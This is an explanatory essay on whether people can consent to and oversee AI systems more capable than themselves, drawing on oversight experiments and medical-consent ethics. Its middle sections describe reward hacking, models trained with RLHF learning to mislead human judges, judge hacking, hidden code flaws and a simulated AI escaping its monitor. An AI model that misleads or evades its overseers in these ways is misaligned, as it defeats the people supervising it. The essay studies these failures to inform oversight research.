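# Human consent to and oversight of AI systems more capable than the people who must agree or supervise

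## What consent and oversight ask of people

People keep authority over AI systems mainly through consent and oversight. Consent means agreeing beforehand to what a system will do, and oversight means watching what it does and stepping in when something goes wrong. Both depend on a person being able to follow what is going on well enough to say no at the right moment. This is harder now that AI systems do some work that the people answerable for it could not have done themselves, and it raises the question of what remains of consent and oversight when a system is far more capable than the person.

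On November 16, 2026, the AI company Anthropic gave several cryptographers a set of AI-generated mathematical results about lattices, the structures behind several US government standards for encryption that should withstand future quantum computers. The main result was a new quantum attack on certain lattice problems, and the cryptographers had to tell everyone who relies on the standards whether the standards were still safe. They answered two weeks later in the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG)'s *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026). They concluded that the new attack needs vastly more computation against the current standards than the best attacks already known, which are themselves far out of practical reach. Even 2^1000 quantum operations, a number with 302 digits, would not come close to breaking the smallest versions. But they expected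 someone to improve the attack soon, and they had used AI models to help optimize it and estimate how much computation it needs. So some of the few people qualified to judge this work did so partly with the help of AI, and a bank's security officer who follows their advice is even further removed from the mathematics.

### Consent and oversight

Consent is a single act of agreement. When it is valid, it makes it permissible for someone to do what would otherwise wrong the person who consents. In *Defective Normative Powers*, Renzo (2022) gives the example of a traveler who is late for a flight and asks to borrow a friend's car. Taking the car without asking would wrong the friend, who has a right that the traveler leave it alone. By saying yes, the friend waives that right, and taking the car no longer wrongs the friend in that way. The loan may still be a bad idea for other reasons, for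 instance because it leaves the friend's family without a car for days.

Renzo adds that consent also protects the person who asks for it, a point that discussions of consent often leave out. The traveler has a strong interest in knowing which duties he owes, since otherwise he may wrong someone without realizing it. A hospital or company that uses an AI system on people is in the same position. If the consent it obtained wasn't genuine, it has wronged those people, even if its paperwork is in order.

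A person consents to an act under some description. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* gives the example of a man who agrees to a physician's touch as part of a cancer exam. He has not agreed to be touched for just any purpose. In medicine, the physician usually supplies the description. When an AI agent asks permission to carry out a plan, the agent may write the description itself, and a person who cannot follow the plan has little else on which to base a decision.

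Oversight is a continuing power to notice and correct. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, define it as a deliberate human activity to reduce the risks of using an AI system for a specific task by monitoring the system and intervening where necessary. Their main example is an AI tool that looks for bleeding in head scans. A radiologist corrects the tool's report on one patient, while other staff track whether its accuracy drifts over weeks. An overseer is any person or AI system that must approve, correct or stop what an AI does, so the radiologist and the other staff are all overseers. Gaube and colleagues hold that to intervene, people must understand enough to see that something is wrong and have the power to act on it. They warn that an organization creates an illusion of control when it gives people the responsibility without that power.

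Someone can consent to something without overseeing it. A patient under anesthetic has agreed to the operation but can't supervise it. Oversight can also happen without consent. A hospital may check its scan-reading tool carefully and never ask patients whether they want a machine to read their scans. An operation wrongs a patient who never validly agreed to it, even if it goes perfectly. By contrast, Gaube and colleagues define effective oversight by whether it makes harm rarer or less severe, so a conscientious overseer who catches nothing has not overseen effectively.

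A person needs to understand less to refuse something than to consent to it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a patient who refuses a safe and useful operation because he has misunderstood a simple medical fact, and there is no time to correct him. Doctors still may not strap him to the bed and operate. One explanation is that refusing an intervention in one's body is often valid even without the information needed for autonomous consent. Something similar seems true of oversight. An overseer who understands nothing can still switch a system off, though this also ends whatever good it was doing, but an overseer who has to approve the right outputs and stop the wrong ones must be able to tell them apart.

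### Three gaps between person and system

A capability asymmetry is a difference in ability so large that the weaker party cannot judge the stronger party's work by redoing it. Three gaps can cause this, and their remedies have little in common, but people who talk about AI "smarter than us" often treat them as one.

The AI may simply know more than the people overseeing it, a gap that can be closed by telling them what they need to know. A patient who has never heard of a drug's side effects can learn the important ones from a paragraph, provided that the writer is honest and picks the right facts.

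Disclosure does much less to close a gap in reasoning ability. A person can have every relevant fact and still be unable to tell whether the conclusion follows, as a casual chess player can see every piece on the board and not understand a grandmaster's move. More disclosure may even make matters worse by burying the one doubtful step.

The last gap is in volume, where a person could judge any single piece of the work but not all of it. In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) argue that this gap comes first in practice. They expect the volume of output in AI laboratories, where AI already writes most of the new code, to overwhelm human review long before the work exceeds what experts can understand. Sampling helps when bad items are fairly common. If one in a hundred of 10,000 items is bad, a reviewer who reads 300 at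 random has about a 95 percent chance of reading at least one bad item. If the only one that matters is a single bad item among the 10,000, the chance of reading it is 3 percent.

Real cases combine these gaps. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had been open since 1859. He had found it with the company's model Claude. The proof consists of 17 million lines of code for a proof-checking program, and no human has read it through, as McBurnett (2026) notes in *After the heroes*. Part of the difficulty is its length. According to Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, Alpöge admitted that he was joking when he first claimed a written version would take 250,000 pages. The true figure is 60,000, and he bet that most of the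 proof was unnecessary, so editing might shorten it considerably. But he also wrote that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line" (quoted in McBurnett, 2026), and people may be unable to follow even a shortened proof.

### Why checking can be easier than producing

People can oversee some of the work of a more capable system because judging work often takes far less ability than doing it. A hard sudoku can take a good solver an hour, but a child can check the finished grid by confirming that each of the nine rows, nine columns and nine boxes contains every digit from 1 to 9, and that the solver has not changed any of the printed clues. The child doesn't need to know how the solver found the answer, or to trust the solver's skill or honesty.

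Someone checking a completed puzzle grid can easily forget to compare it with the puzzle printed in the newspaper, and a grid can satisfy every rule yet solve a different puzzle. Mathematicians who use software to check AI-written proofs face the same risk, because the program can confirm every step of a proof whose theorem differs slightly from the one people meant. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the Lean and Mathlib communities, reports that volunteers ruled this out for the Riemann proof by comparing its theorem with a statement experts had already vetted.

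Sudoku is easy to check because the rules settle what counts as correct and the finished grid contains all the evidence. If either condition fails, checking loses some of its advantage over solving. If the solver says that the puzzle has only one solution, the filled-in grid doesn't prove it, and the child would have to rule out every alternative, which is a solver's work. Claims that something does not exist are often hard to check for the same reason. The cryptographers faced one when Anthropic reported, besides its attack, that it had found no better quantum attack on a different family of lattices, the unstructured ones. CIRG counted this, together with some supporting theorems, as meaningful evidence that systems built on those lattices are secure. But a search that found nothing leaves nothing to inspect, so its value as evidence depends on how hard and how well someone looked. The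 group urged AI laboratories to disclose what they tried, which systems resisted and how much effort they spent on each.

Much ordinary work has no rules that settle whether it was done well. It may take years to find out whether a treatment plan or a business strategy was good, if anyone ever does, and the person who judges it today needs much of the knowledge that went into making it.

When AI makes work quick to produce, checking it can also become the more demanding task. In October 2026 the AI company OpenAI released papers on 372 open mathematical problems, many of them fully solved. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) estimates that each result took an average of about three hours of ordinary computing, at a cost of very roughly 100 to 1,000 dollars. Four days after the release, three of the proofs had been withdrawn and 14 others had needed repairs, which the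 paper considers normal in frontier mathematics. Complete machine-checkable proofs came with 42 percent of the results, but nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. The rest needed human readers, and a specialist can spend more than three hours on one difficult paper.

### Training on approval

Overseers do more than accept or reject finished work. Their judgments also help to make the systems they will later have to supervise.

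Developers first train a language model to predict text, then train it to give answers people approve of. In the standard method, people compare pairs of answers to the same request and pick the better one. A second model, the reward model, learns from these choices to score any answer. Under the usual formula, a rater prefers answer A to answer B with probability 1 / (1 + *e*^(−(*r*(A) − *r*(B)))), where *r*(A) and *r*(B) are the answers' scores. Equal scores give an even chance, and a one-point lead gives about 73 percent. Developers fit the scores to make the choices people actually made as likely as possible. The language model then writes many answers, the reward model scores them, and each round of training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. Developers can also have another AI compare the answers by following written instructions, which saves human time but misses whatever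 that AI can't detect. For code and mathematics, they often use automatic tests instead of a rater.

In every version, the score drives the training, and the score is only a stand-in for good work. Reward hacking is learning in training to score well with the overseer without doing the task well. Bodkin and colleagues list incomplete implementations and faked tests among its forms in AI-written software. A model can do this without intending to deceive. For example, raters might compare two summaries of a long document, one accurate and full of caveats, the other fluent but containing an invented figure. Raters with no time to open the document will often choose the fluent one. Over thousands of such comparisons, the model learns that fluency raises its score and that accuracy does not when nobody checks it.

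This problem gets worse when the AI system is more capable than its overseer. If the overseer cannot tell a sound argument from a convincing unsound one, both earn the same score, and training tends to favor whichever is easier to produce. The overseer's mistakes also stop being random. Suppose an examiner misses one error in ten. If her students have never seen her mark, she lets through roughly a tenth of their errors. If they practice against her for a year and keep whatever earned a pass, their remaining errors will mostly be the kind she misses, and her pass rate can rise while the work gets worse. Methods meant to let overseers supervise AI systems that outperform them at the task are called scalable oversight, and they have to work on output that training has already fitted to the overseer's weaknesses.

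### Two claims about a large gap

One view is that a large enough gap in capability makes consent and oversight impossible, even if people keep signing forms. The essay *Consent across power differentials* argues that someone with a great deal of control over another person can manipulate any sign that he is respecting that person's wishes, even without meaning to. For example, a babysitter who wants to honor a child's preferences has also done much to shape what the child says it wants. On oversight, Bodkin and colleagues call approval of AI-written work meaningless if the people approving it don't understand it. The Association for Human Mathematics made a similar complaint in its *AHM Statement on the Announced Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), which said that no human being can reasonably claim to understand the proof or to be responsible for it. The association also said that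 no mathematician could confirm the proof with full certainty. That claim now looks weaker, since several independent checking programs accepted the proof within a day. The point about responsibility is harder to dismiss, because a program can confirm a theorem without giving anyone an understanding of it.

The rival view is that people can still consent to and oversee more capable systems, but the gap in ability changes what consent and oversight require. Patients cannot redo their surgeons' work, yet informed consent lets one non-expert veto the advice of many experts, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out. If that veto is worth having, consent cannot require patients to match their surgeons' ability. It must depend on things a patient can have, such as an understanding of what is at stake for her and a real chance to refuse. Similarly, an overseer who cannot redo a system's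 work may still be able to check it or track how often the system is wrong.

Experiments can help decide between these views for oversight. Researchers can have a weaker judge supervise a stronger AI on questions whose answers the researchers know but the judge does not, and count how many wrong answers the judge approves. Consent cannot be tested as directly, because experiments can show what people understood when they agreed and whether the system talked them into it, but how much understanding valid consent requires is a moral question. The answers for oversight and consent may therefore differ. For example, hospital staff could be able to supervise an AI system well even though patients cannot validly consent to it.

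## Measuring the gap and the worth of an approval

An experiment on oversight needs to measure both how far apart the AI and its overseer are in ability and how often the overseer approves bad work. The usual ways of measuring the gap in ability can give quite different results for the same AI and overseer.

### Ways to measure the gap

The simplest way to measure the gap between an AI system and its overseer is to give both the same tasks and count how many each solves alone. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) reports these rates for the stronger models in its experiments and for the weaker models that judged them. On a set of abstract grid puzzles, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 62.5 percent and its judge, Gemini 3 Flash, solved 12.5 percent. On programming problems, the larger of two Qwen models solved 73.7 percent and the smaller one 65.2 percent.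 But these rates measure how well each side produces answers, and an overseer has to judge them. A child who can check a sudoku but not solve one would score zero on this measure despite being able to judge the answers.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, used benchmark rank instead. They chose a model near the top of public leaderboards to argue and lower-ranked models to judge. Rank reflects a broad mix of abilities, perhaps including persuasion, which a count of solved puzzles leaves out. But rank gives only an order, so the model in tenth place may be almost as good as the leader or far behind. Members of the public also judged some of the debates, and leaderboards don't include them, so the size of the gap between them and the arguing model is an informed guess.

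Elo ratings, which come from chess, do give a distance. If the overseer has rating *O* and the AI has rating *A*, the overseer's expected score against the AI is

1 / (1 + 10^((*A* − *O*)/400)).

An overseer with an equal rating should score 50 percent, one 200 points behind 24 percent, one 400 points behind about 9 percent, and one 800 points behind 1 percent. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) equates 400 points with exactly what a player gains from ten times as many independent attempts. Suppose two players are equally able, but one keeps the best of ten tries and the other gets only one. Each of the eleven tries is equally likely to be the best, so the player with one try wins one time in eleven, or about 9 percent.

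An Elo rating measures how well a player does at one game against one pool of opponents. Researchers often measure general ability with ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers and pick the one they prefer. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) uses these ratings but warns that they may partly reflect what people like. This complicates a study of oversight, because a model that has only become better at pleasing people will look more able.

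The measure closest to an overseer's work is skill at telling right answers from wrong ones. Researchers show the overseer a mixture of both and record her verdicts. Plain accuracy can mislead, since an overseer who approves everything is 90 percent accurate when 90 percent of the answers are right. Elasky and colleagues therefore score the verdicts on right and wrong answers separately, from 0 to 1, and average the two scores. The overseer who approves everything gets 0.95 for the right answers, 0 for the wrong ones and 0.47 overall. In their experiments, this skill was more informative than success at answering alone, and adding an AI critic helped only if the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. The result depends on which errors the sample contains, because an overseer who catches careless mistakes may miss the ones an AI still makes after a year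 of training against her verdicts.

### What an approval tells you

Suppose 90 percent of an AI's proposals are sound and the overseer approves 95 percent of the sound ones. Out of 1,000 proposals, she approves 855 of the 900 sound ones. The worth of her approval then depends on the false approval rate, which is the share of bad proposals she approves.

| False approval rate | Bad proposals approved (of 100) | Total approved (of 1,000) | Approved proposals that are sound |
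|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20 | 875 | 97.7% |
| 80% | 80 | 935 | 91.4% |
| 95% | 95 | 950 | 90.0% |

In general, if a share *b* of proposals is sound and the overseer approves a share *t* of the sound ones and *f* of the bad ones, an approved proposal is sound with probability *bt* / (*bt* + (1 − *b*)*f*). When *f* equals *t*, this probability is *b*. The overseer in the bottom row added nothing, since anyone who knew the AI's record already knew that a proposal was 90 percent likely to be sound. She also did some harm by rejecting 50 proposals, 45 of which were sound.

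The worst overseer in the table approves the most proposals. A manager who tracks only the approval rate would see it rise from 87.5 to 95 percent and might conclude that the AI had improved.

The percentages in the last column are all high because most of the AI's proposals were sound to begin with. If only half were sound, 83 percent of approved proposals would be sound at a false approval rate of 20 percent, and 54 percent at a rate of 80 percent. Even with the better AI, a careless overseer approves 95 bad proposals and a careful one approves 20, a difference that matters a great deal if a single bad proposal can wipe a hospital's records.

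### How training can raise the false approval rate

Training on approval also rewards unsound work that convinces the overseer, so it can raise the false approval rate, especially when the task is too hard for the AI to improve much at it. Elasky and colleagues note that during training, an overseer who rejects good work withholds a reward, but one who approves bad work teaches the model that bad work is acceptable.

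Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this on people in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They applied reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the standard training on human preferences, to two small language models, one that answered questions about long stories and one that wrote short programs. People then judged answers from before and after the training, on 250 questions per task, without being told which version had written them. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes to decide which of two answers about a story was right, and could see the story and the model's argument. Ten students with programming experience had ten minutes per program and could write and run their own tests.

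After training, people approved the models' work 6 to 14 percentage points more often, but the work was barely more correct. The false approval rate rose sharply. Wen and colleagues calculated this rate only on questions that the models got wrong both before and after training, so a change in the mix of questions could not explain the rise.

| Task and training reward | False approval rate before | After |
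|---|---|---|
| Stories, reward model for this task | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Stories, general reward model | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Judges checking programs spent slightly longer on the trained model's work and wrote slightly more tests. But the model's wrong programs had become harder to read and often passed every test the judges thought of. On the stories, the trained model defended its wrong answers more consistently and invented more believable evidence. When Wen and colleagues instead rewarded true correctness, the work improved and people mistook wrong answers for right ones far less often.

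Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the study's code and reported serious problems in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (2026). During training, the software cut each story to about a tenth of its usual length, which left too little information to settle the question in 86 to 88 percent of the examples. The reward model received none of the story. The language model therefore had little chance of learning to answer correctly, and the reward model could not assess whether an answer was correct.

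Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the general reward model, but they used a newer language model, asked it to reason step by step and gave both models the full story. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 percent. In their rerun of the original setup, accuracy had fallen as reward rose. When they cut the stories again but kept their other changes, accuracy no longer fell, but the model learned little. They did not repeat the study with human judges or retrain on the other two rewards, so nobody knows the false approval rate for the corrected version. Wen and colleagues replied, in a section of *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, that such cuts are common in popular training software. They had withheld the story from the reward model to imitate people who have no time to check a long text.

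False approvals did rise for the models that people judged, but the study is weak evidence that ordinary training has the same effect. It seems to matter a lot whether whoever gives the reward can see the evidence. A reward model without the story can only judge how convincing an argument sounds, but if it has the story, the model being trained could earn more reward by being right. An overseer who has all the evidence but cannot follow it may be little better off than one who never received it, so the flawed experiment may resemble oversight across a large capability gap more than its critics' version does.

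Training can also teach a model both to do better work and to mislead its judge. Carro and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment by Wells and colleagues in which training with a weaker AI judge made models more accurate at mathematics but also taught them judge hacking, which means winning over a judge by exploiting its predictable errors.

### Sandwiching

To test whether a method helps weak overseers, researchers need tasks that the overseers cannot judge well themselves but someone else can. In 2021 Ajeya Cotra, an AI risk researcher, proposed a design called sandwiching, which uses tasks on which a model is more capable than ordinary people but less capable than experts. The non-experts try to get reliable work out of the model without help from the experts, who only score the result at the end. The non-experts are in roughly the position that everyone would be in with a system more capable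 than any human expert.

Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) tried a simplified version in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*. Participants answered multiple-choice questions while chatting with an AI assistant that they knew to be unreliable. Some questions came from academic and professional exams, and others were about a long story that participants had only five minutes to consult. The study used answer keys in place of live experts.

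| Correct answers | Exam questions | Story questions |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone, best method | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

People using the assistant did better than either they or the assistant did alone. They learned to trust it on single facts and to distrust its arithmetic and long chains of reasoning. Some restarted the conversation and asked about each answer choice separately, to see whether its answers would contradict each other.

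These results come from only four people per task and 100 questions per condition. Bowman and colleagues dropped a fifth participant from each group who did too well without help, since a sandwiching experiment requires people who lack some of the model's knowledge or skill. They also told participants the right answer after each question, so participants could learn which ways of using the assistant worked. A real overseer often gets no such feedback. The assistant also made people more confident as well as more accurate. When the group's combined vote on an exam question reached 99 percent confidence, the highest the scale allowed, it was right 81 percent of the time.

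### How much of the gap a method closes

Researchers often sum up such results as the performance gap recovered, the share of the distance between a weak baseline and an upper limit that a method closes. *Bayesian WeakS-to-Strong from Text Classification to Generation* (2024) credits the measure to Burns and colleagues (2023) and gives it as

(*P* − *W*) / (*S* − *W*),

where *P* is the performance with the method, *W* the weak baseline and *S* the strong upper limit. Burns and colleagues used it for experiments in which a weak model's answers, mistakes included, serve as training material for a stronger one. The upper limit there is the strong model after training on correct answers.

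The formula gives (75.4 − 57.2) / (90.0 − 57.2), or 55 percent, for the exam questions in the sandwiching experiment when unaided people are the baseline and experts are the limit. But the model alone got 65.6 percent right, and with that as the baseline, people and model together recovered only 40 percent of the gap. Both calculations are correct, so a reported figure means little without its baseline.

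A model can also recover much of the gap and still perform poorly. In a mathematics experiment in *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?* (2025), the weak model solved 11.4 percent of the problems, the upper limit was 19.6 percent, and the standard method reached 16.8 percent. That recovers 66 percent of the gap, but the model still failed on about five problems in six. *Discrepancies are Virtue* (2025) notes that the share recovered usually lies between 0 and 100 percent. In the mathematics experiment, however, a better method solved 21.8 percent of the problems and so recovered 127 percent of the gap. This was possible because the upper limit was only the best result of one kind of training.

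### When the gap grows

Sandwiching tests one gap at a time. Engels and colleagues studied how the chance of successful oversight changes as the gap widens. They had language models play four games in which one side tries to get away with something and the other tries to stop it. In one, a party game, a group must find the hidden traitor. In another, two AI systems debate before a weaker judge, who decides which is right. In the third, the overseer searches computer code for deliberately hidden flaws, and in the fourth, a simulated story, an AI tries to escape its monitor. The researchers gave each model separate Elo ratings as overseer and as opponent, and compared these with its general rating from Chatbot Arena.

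The researchers expected a model's skill at a game to stay flat until the model has enough general ability to play at all, then rise in a straight line as that ability grows, and level off once there is nothing left to learn, as in tic-tac-toe. Models showed roughly this pattern in a simple counting game. In the four oversight games, the important difference was how steeply each side's skill rose. Debate judges improved with general ability, while more able debaters were no better at fooling them. In the code game, attackers gained more than overseers, but mostly by producing more hidden flaws that worked. Those flaws were no harder to spot when a stronger model had written them.

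Engels and colleagues then calculated how much a chain of overseers could help. A trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then becomes the trusted overseer of a still stronger one. Each step is more likely to succeed than direct oversight of the strongest model because the gap is smaller. But every step must succeed, so the overall chance of success is the product of the chances at each step.

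Whether a chain of overseers helps depends on which side the game favors. In the simplest case, both sides gain one point of game skill for each point of general ability. If the game favors neither side, a single overseer has a 9 percent chance against a system 400 points ahead. Splitting the gap into two steps of 200 points gives each step a 24 percent chance and the whole chain about 6 percent. If the game instead gives the overseer a 400-point advantage over an equally able opponent, a single overseer has a 9 percent chance against a system 800 points ahead. Splitting that gap into four steps of 200 points gives each step a 76 percent chance and the whole chain 33 percent, so oversight still fails two times out of three. A fifth step would lower the chain's chance slightly.

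For a system 400 points more able than the first overseer, with the best number of steps in each game, Engels and colleagues estimate these chances of success:

| Game | Estimated success | Effect of general ability on skill |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% | Judges improve, debaters do not |
| Finding the traitor | 13.5% | Both improve, the group more |
| Hidden flaws in code | 10.0% | Both improve, attackers more |
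| Simulated escape | 9.4% | Monitors improve, the escaping AI hardly does |

Debate has by far the highest success rate, but that rate is less than two percentage points above chance, since a judge who tosses a coin is right half the time. An overseer who guessed in the other games would almost never succeed. Success generally falls further as the gap grows, and in debate it settles near 50 percent. Longer chains help more as the gap widens in every game except the code game, where two steps work best over a middle range of gaps and a single overseer works best beyond it.

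These figures are extrapolations. The models in the study spanned only 274 points of general ability, so no pair was 400 points apart, and no one ran an actual chain. The calculation also treats the steps as independent, but a flawed model that passes one check becomes the overseer at the next, where it might miss the same flaw or deliberately let it through. The opponents were also instructed to deceive, and a model that had practiced deception in training might be better at it.

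### The missing answer key

All of these tests depend on ground truth, meaning a correct answer that the experimenters know and the overseer doesn't. Without it, nobody can count false approvals or measure how much of a gap a method has closed. Elo ratings also depend on it, because someone has to decide who won. In the simulated escape, another language model decided.

Ground truth is often missing where people most need oversight. Nobody can measure how often the cryptographers who assessed Anthropic's lattice results would approve a flawed attack, because that would require a collection of similar attacks with known flaws. Researchers instead test overseers on questions with known answers and hope that the results carry over. But those answers are usually known because someone could solve or check the questions, so the test questions are likely to be easier to oversee than the ones that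 matter. Elasky and colleagues chose code and logic puzzles because they could verify the answers automatically, and they hypothesize that their findings extend to work that no program can check. Bowman and colleagues hope that sandwiching will eventually yield methods reliable enough to work the first time, without experts to score the result. Even a long record of success in such experiments would leave some doubt about whether the methods would work on a system more capable than the experts who wrote the answer key.

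## Deciding what a person must be told and must understand

How much a person must understand to consent is a moral question, so there is no set of correct answers to check against. Philosophers and lawyers have argued about it mostly in medicine, where people have long agreed to things they could not have judged for themselves.

### The elements of consent

Bioethicists usually divide informed consent into five elements, listed in *Disclosure and Consent to Medical Research Participation* (Bromwich and Millum, 2013). The person must be capable of making the decision. Whoever asks for her consent must give her the relevant information, and she must understand the proposed act well enough. She must decide voluntarily, free from threats and manipulation, and she must show that she agrees, for instance by signing a form.

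Two of these elements concern information. The disclosure condition requires whoever seeks consent to reveal certain information, and the understanding condition requires the person consenting to grasp certain information.

The law has three standards for what a doctor must disclose. The professional standard requires doctors to disclose what others in their field customarily mention. The reasonable person standard requires them to disclose what a reasonable patient would find pertinent, and the individual standard requires what this particular patient would find pertinent, given her own and perhaps unusual values. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, American, English and Welsh courts have largely moved away from the professional standard, partly because they think patients should decide what is relevant to them. A new AI system makes the first two standards harder to apply,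 because doctors have not yet developed customs for what to disclose about it, and a reasonable patient may not know whether she would want to hear about a kind of risk she has never imagined.

### How little trial participants understand

Guidelines for medical research ask for a great deal. One international list has 26 items that every volunteer must hear about and nine more for particular settings, and the researcher must make sure that the volunteer has adequately understood them. Millum and Bromwich (2021) compare this standard with the evidence in *Informed Consent: What Must Be Disclosed and What Must Be Understood?*

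In a 2001 survey by Joffe and colleagues of American cancer patients in clinical trials, 29 percent wrongly believed that the trial treatment was proven to be the best for their type of cancer, and another 40 percent were unsure. Sixty-four percent did not recognize that taking part carried risks beyond those of standard treatment.

Explaining again doesn't always help. In 2019 Beskow and Weinfurt asked a panel of experts which facts people must understand before they can validly agree to take part in a biobank, a store of samples for future research. A third of potential participants still did not understand all of these facts after a review and a second test. For several of the facts, more than 30 percent of the experts were then unwilling to turn away people who still did not understand them.

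If the guidelines are right about what valid consent requires, researchers routinely wrong the people they study. The experts' second thoughts suggest that valid consent may require less than the guidelines state.

### Four answers and two risks

The most demanding views of consent require understanding. Faden and Beauchamp hold that a person authorizes an act autonomously only if she understands its nature, purpose, risks and benefits, and the alternatives. It doesn't matter where she learned this, so a heart surgeon who needs heart surgery may not need to be told anything. Manson and O'Neill see consent as communication between two people, which fails unless the person consenting understands what the other had to disclose. Dougherty (2020), in *Informed Consent, Disclosure, and Understanding*, points out that on both views invalid consent is common in medicine today.

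Sreenivasan asks for much less. In his view, people need to know what it means to consent and roughly what will happen to them, such as injections. Researchers must take reasonable steps to explain the rest, but they need not succeed. He has in mind trials that independent reviewers have already judged worth the risk for the participants themselves. He argues that we should treat an ignorant decision to join such a trial no differently from an ignorant decision to stay out.

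Millum and Bromwich also think that little understanding is necessary, and they support this with two cases about a drug with four risks, A, B, C and D.

| | Risk nobody knows | Risk the researcher withholds |
|---|---|---|
| Researcher knows of | A and B | A, B and C |
| Researcher discloses | A, B and possible unknown risks | A, B and possible unknown risks |
| Participant understands | Everything she discloses | Everything she discloses |
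| Consent | Valid | Invalid |

The two participants have the same information, and neither can protect himself better than the other. If valid consent depended only on what the participant understands, both would have given it or neither would. The difference is that the researcher withheld risk C from one of them. She controlled which facts he could weigh, and so took over part of a decision that belonged to him. Millum and Bromwich call this fraudulent disclosure, even when the researcher doesn't intend to cheat anyone. In 1963, researchers at a Brooklyn hospital injected live cancer cells into 22 chronically ill patients without telling them what the cells were. The researchers said that the word "cancer" would only have caused needless anxiety. On this account, withholding that fact still invalidated the patients' consent.

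A defender of the guidelines could reply that the second participant fails to understand something he should have been told. Millum and Bromwich ask why valid consent should require understanding exactly what the researcher happens to know. The reason can't be that this knowledge is enough to protect a participant's interests, since the first participant lacks the same fact and still consents validly. Nor can the test be whatever the participant could have found out. An acquaintance of his might have read about risk C in an unpublished study, and it would be odd if that made his consent invalid.

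*Understanding, Communication, and Consent* (Millum and Bromwich, 2018) concludes that the person asking for consent must disclose a fact if she knows it, has reason to think it relevant to the decision, and judges that the other person would reasonably expect to hear it. She must also use terms she has reason to think he can follow, because explaining a fact in jargon can control his decision as much as withholding it. He needs to understand much less than she must disclose. He must know that he is giving consent, how to give or refuse it, and what he is consenting to. The paper bases the last requirement on the fact that consent gives permission. A patient who agrees to a blood test, for example, must understand that he is permitting someone to put a needle in his arm and take blood.

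The two cases show that disclosure matters for reasons other than understanding. They don't show that people can consent without understanding the known risks, since both participants understand A and B. Millum and Bromwich argue for that claim separately. They say we can make sense of someone agreeing to an injection without knowing its risks, but not without knowing that it is an injection. This seems right about what it takes to agree to something. It doesn't settle whether the agreement waives a right, and their clearest examples of a successful waiver involve risks that the researcher doesn't know either.

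Millum and Bromwich can explain why it would often be wrong to go ahead even when consent may be valid. Billy, who has epilepsy, stares out of the window while a doctor describes an experimental brain implant. He knows that surgeons will open his skull, so his consent may be valid. But researchers also have a duty to help people decide well, and that duty grows with what is at stake. Millum and Bromwich therefore agree that enrolling Billy would be wrong.

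### When the asker has done all it can

Dougherty agrees that a failure to disclose can invalidate consent. If a surgeon doesn't mention that removing the prostate will make a patient sterile, and the patient would have refused had he known, the surgeon cannot appeal to the signed form. Dougherty thinks this is because the surgeon had a duty to put the patient in a good enough position to choose. That duty requires only what one can reasonably expect of the surgeon. A patient who ticks a box without reading a clear form is responsible for his own ignorance.

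But Dougherty thinks consent can also fail when the asker has done everything possible. In one example, a refugee is trapped in a shelter half destroyed by mortar fire. A medic can pull him out now, with a 50 percent risk of paralysis. She can wait for engineers who could free him safely, with a 10 percent chance that the shelter collapses first and kills him. Or she can prop up the roof with a beam, which would crush his foot. He gives a thumbs-up, but they share no language, and she has managed to convey through gestures only that she could move him.

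Dougherty argues that the refugee's thumbs-up cannot justify moving him, even though the medic has deceived nobody and neglected nothing. He doesn't know about the risk of paralysis or that he has other options, so he cannot give valid consent. The medic has to do what is best for him, as she would if he were unconscious. A thumbs-down might still count against moving him, because refusing requires less understanding than consenting.

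Dougherty does not require the refugee to understand everything. A patient who cannot grasp what a side effect is can still accept the risk if she knows that it exists and roughly how likely and how bad it is, but she can't accept it in this way if she knows none of that.

### A risk that cannot be put into words

None of these philosophers discusses AI here, so applying their views to it is an inference. Suppose a hospital's AI recommends an infusion and predicts its effects from a patient's genes and medical history. In the simplest case, the AI reports a 3 percent chance of permanent kidney damage, and nobody can follow how it reached that number. The patient knows what the harm is, how bad it would be and how likely it is. If the number is reliable, neither Dougherty nor Millum and Bromwich have to require that she understand the calculation. *Can AI Respect Patient Autonomy?* defends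 a related view, that using an AI whose workings nobody can inspect does not necessarily deprive patients of the information that informed consent requires.

Now suppose the risk itself is hard to explain. The infusion would change how her body responds to many later illnesses, in a pattern that medicine has no name for. Every summary the AI produces makes the danger sound either trivial or dreadful, and doctors who test these summaries find that patients misunderstand the risk. The patient knows that she will receive an infusion and that the AI has found some risk, but she has no idea how large it is.

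The two accounts disagree about this case. On Millum and Bromwich's account, her consent appears to be valid, because she knows what she is permitting and the hospital has hidden nothing and tried every explanation it has. On Dougherty's, she is in the refugee's position, so her consent is invalid even though the hospital has done nothing wrong. The hospital could not defend itself by saying that nobody could have explained the risk. Nor could it compare itself to the researcher in another of Dougherty's examples, who gives a patient radium in 1900 before anyone knows the dangers, because the hospital, unlike the researcher, knows that its patient is badly placed to choose.

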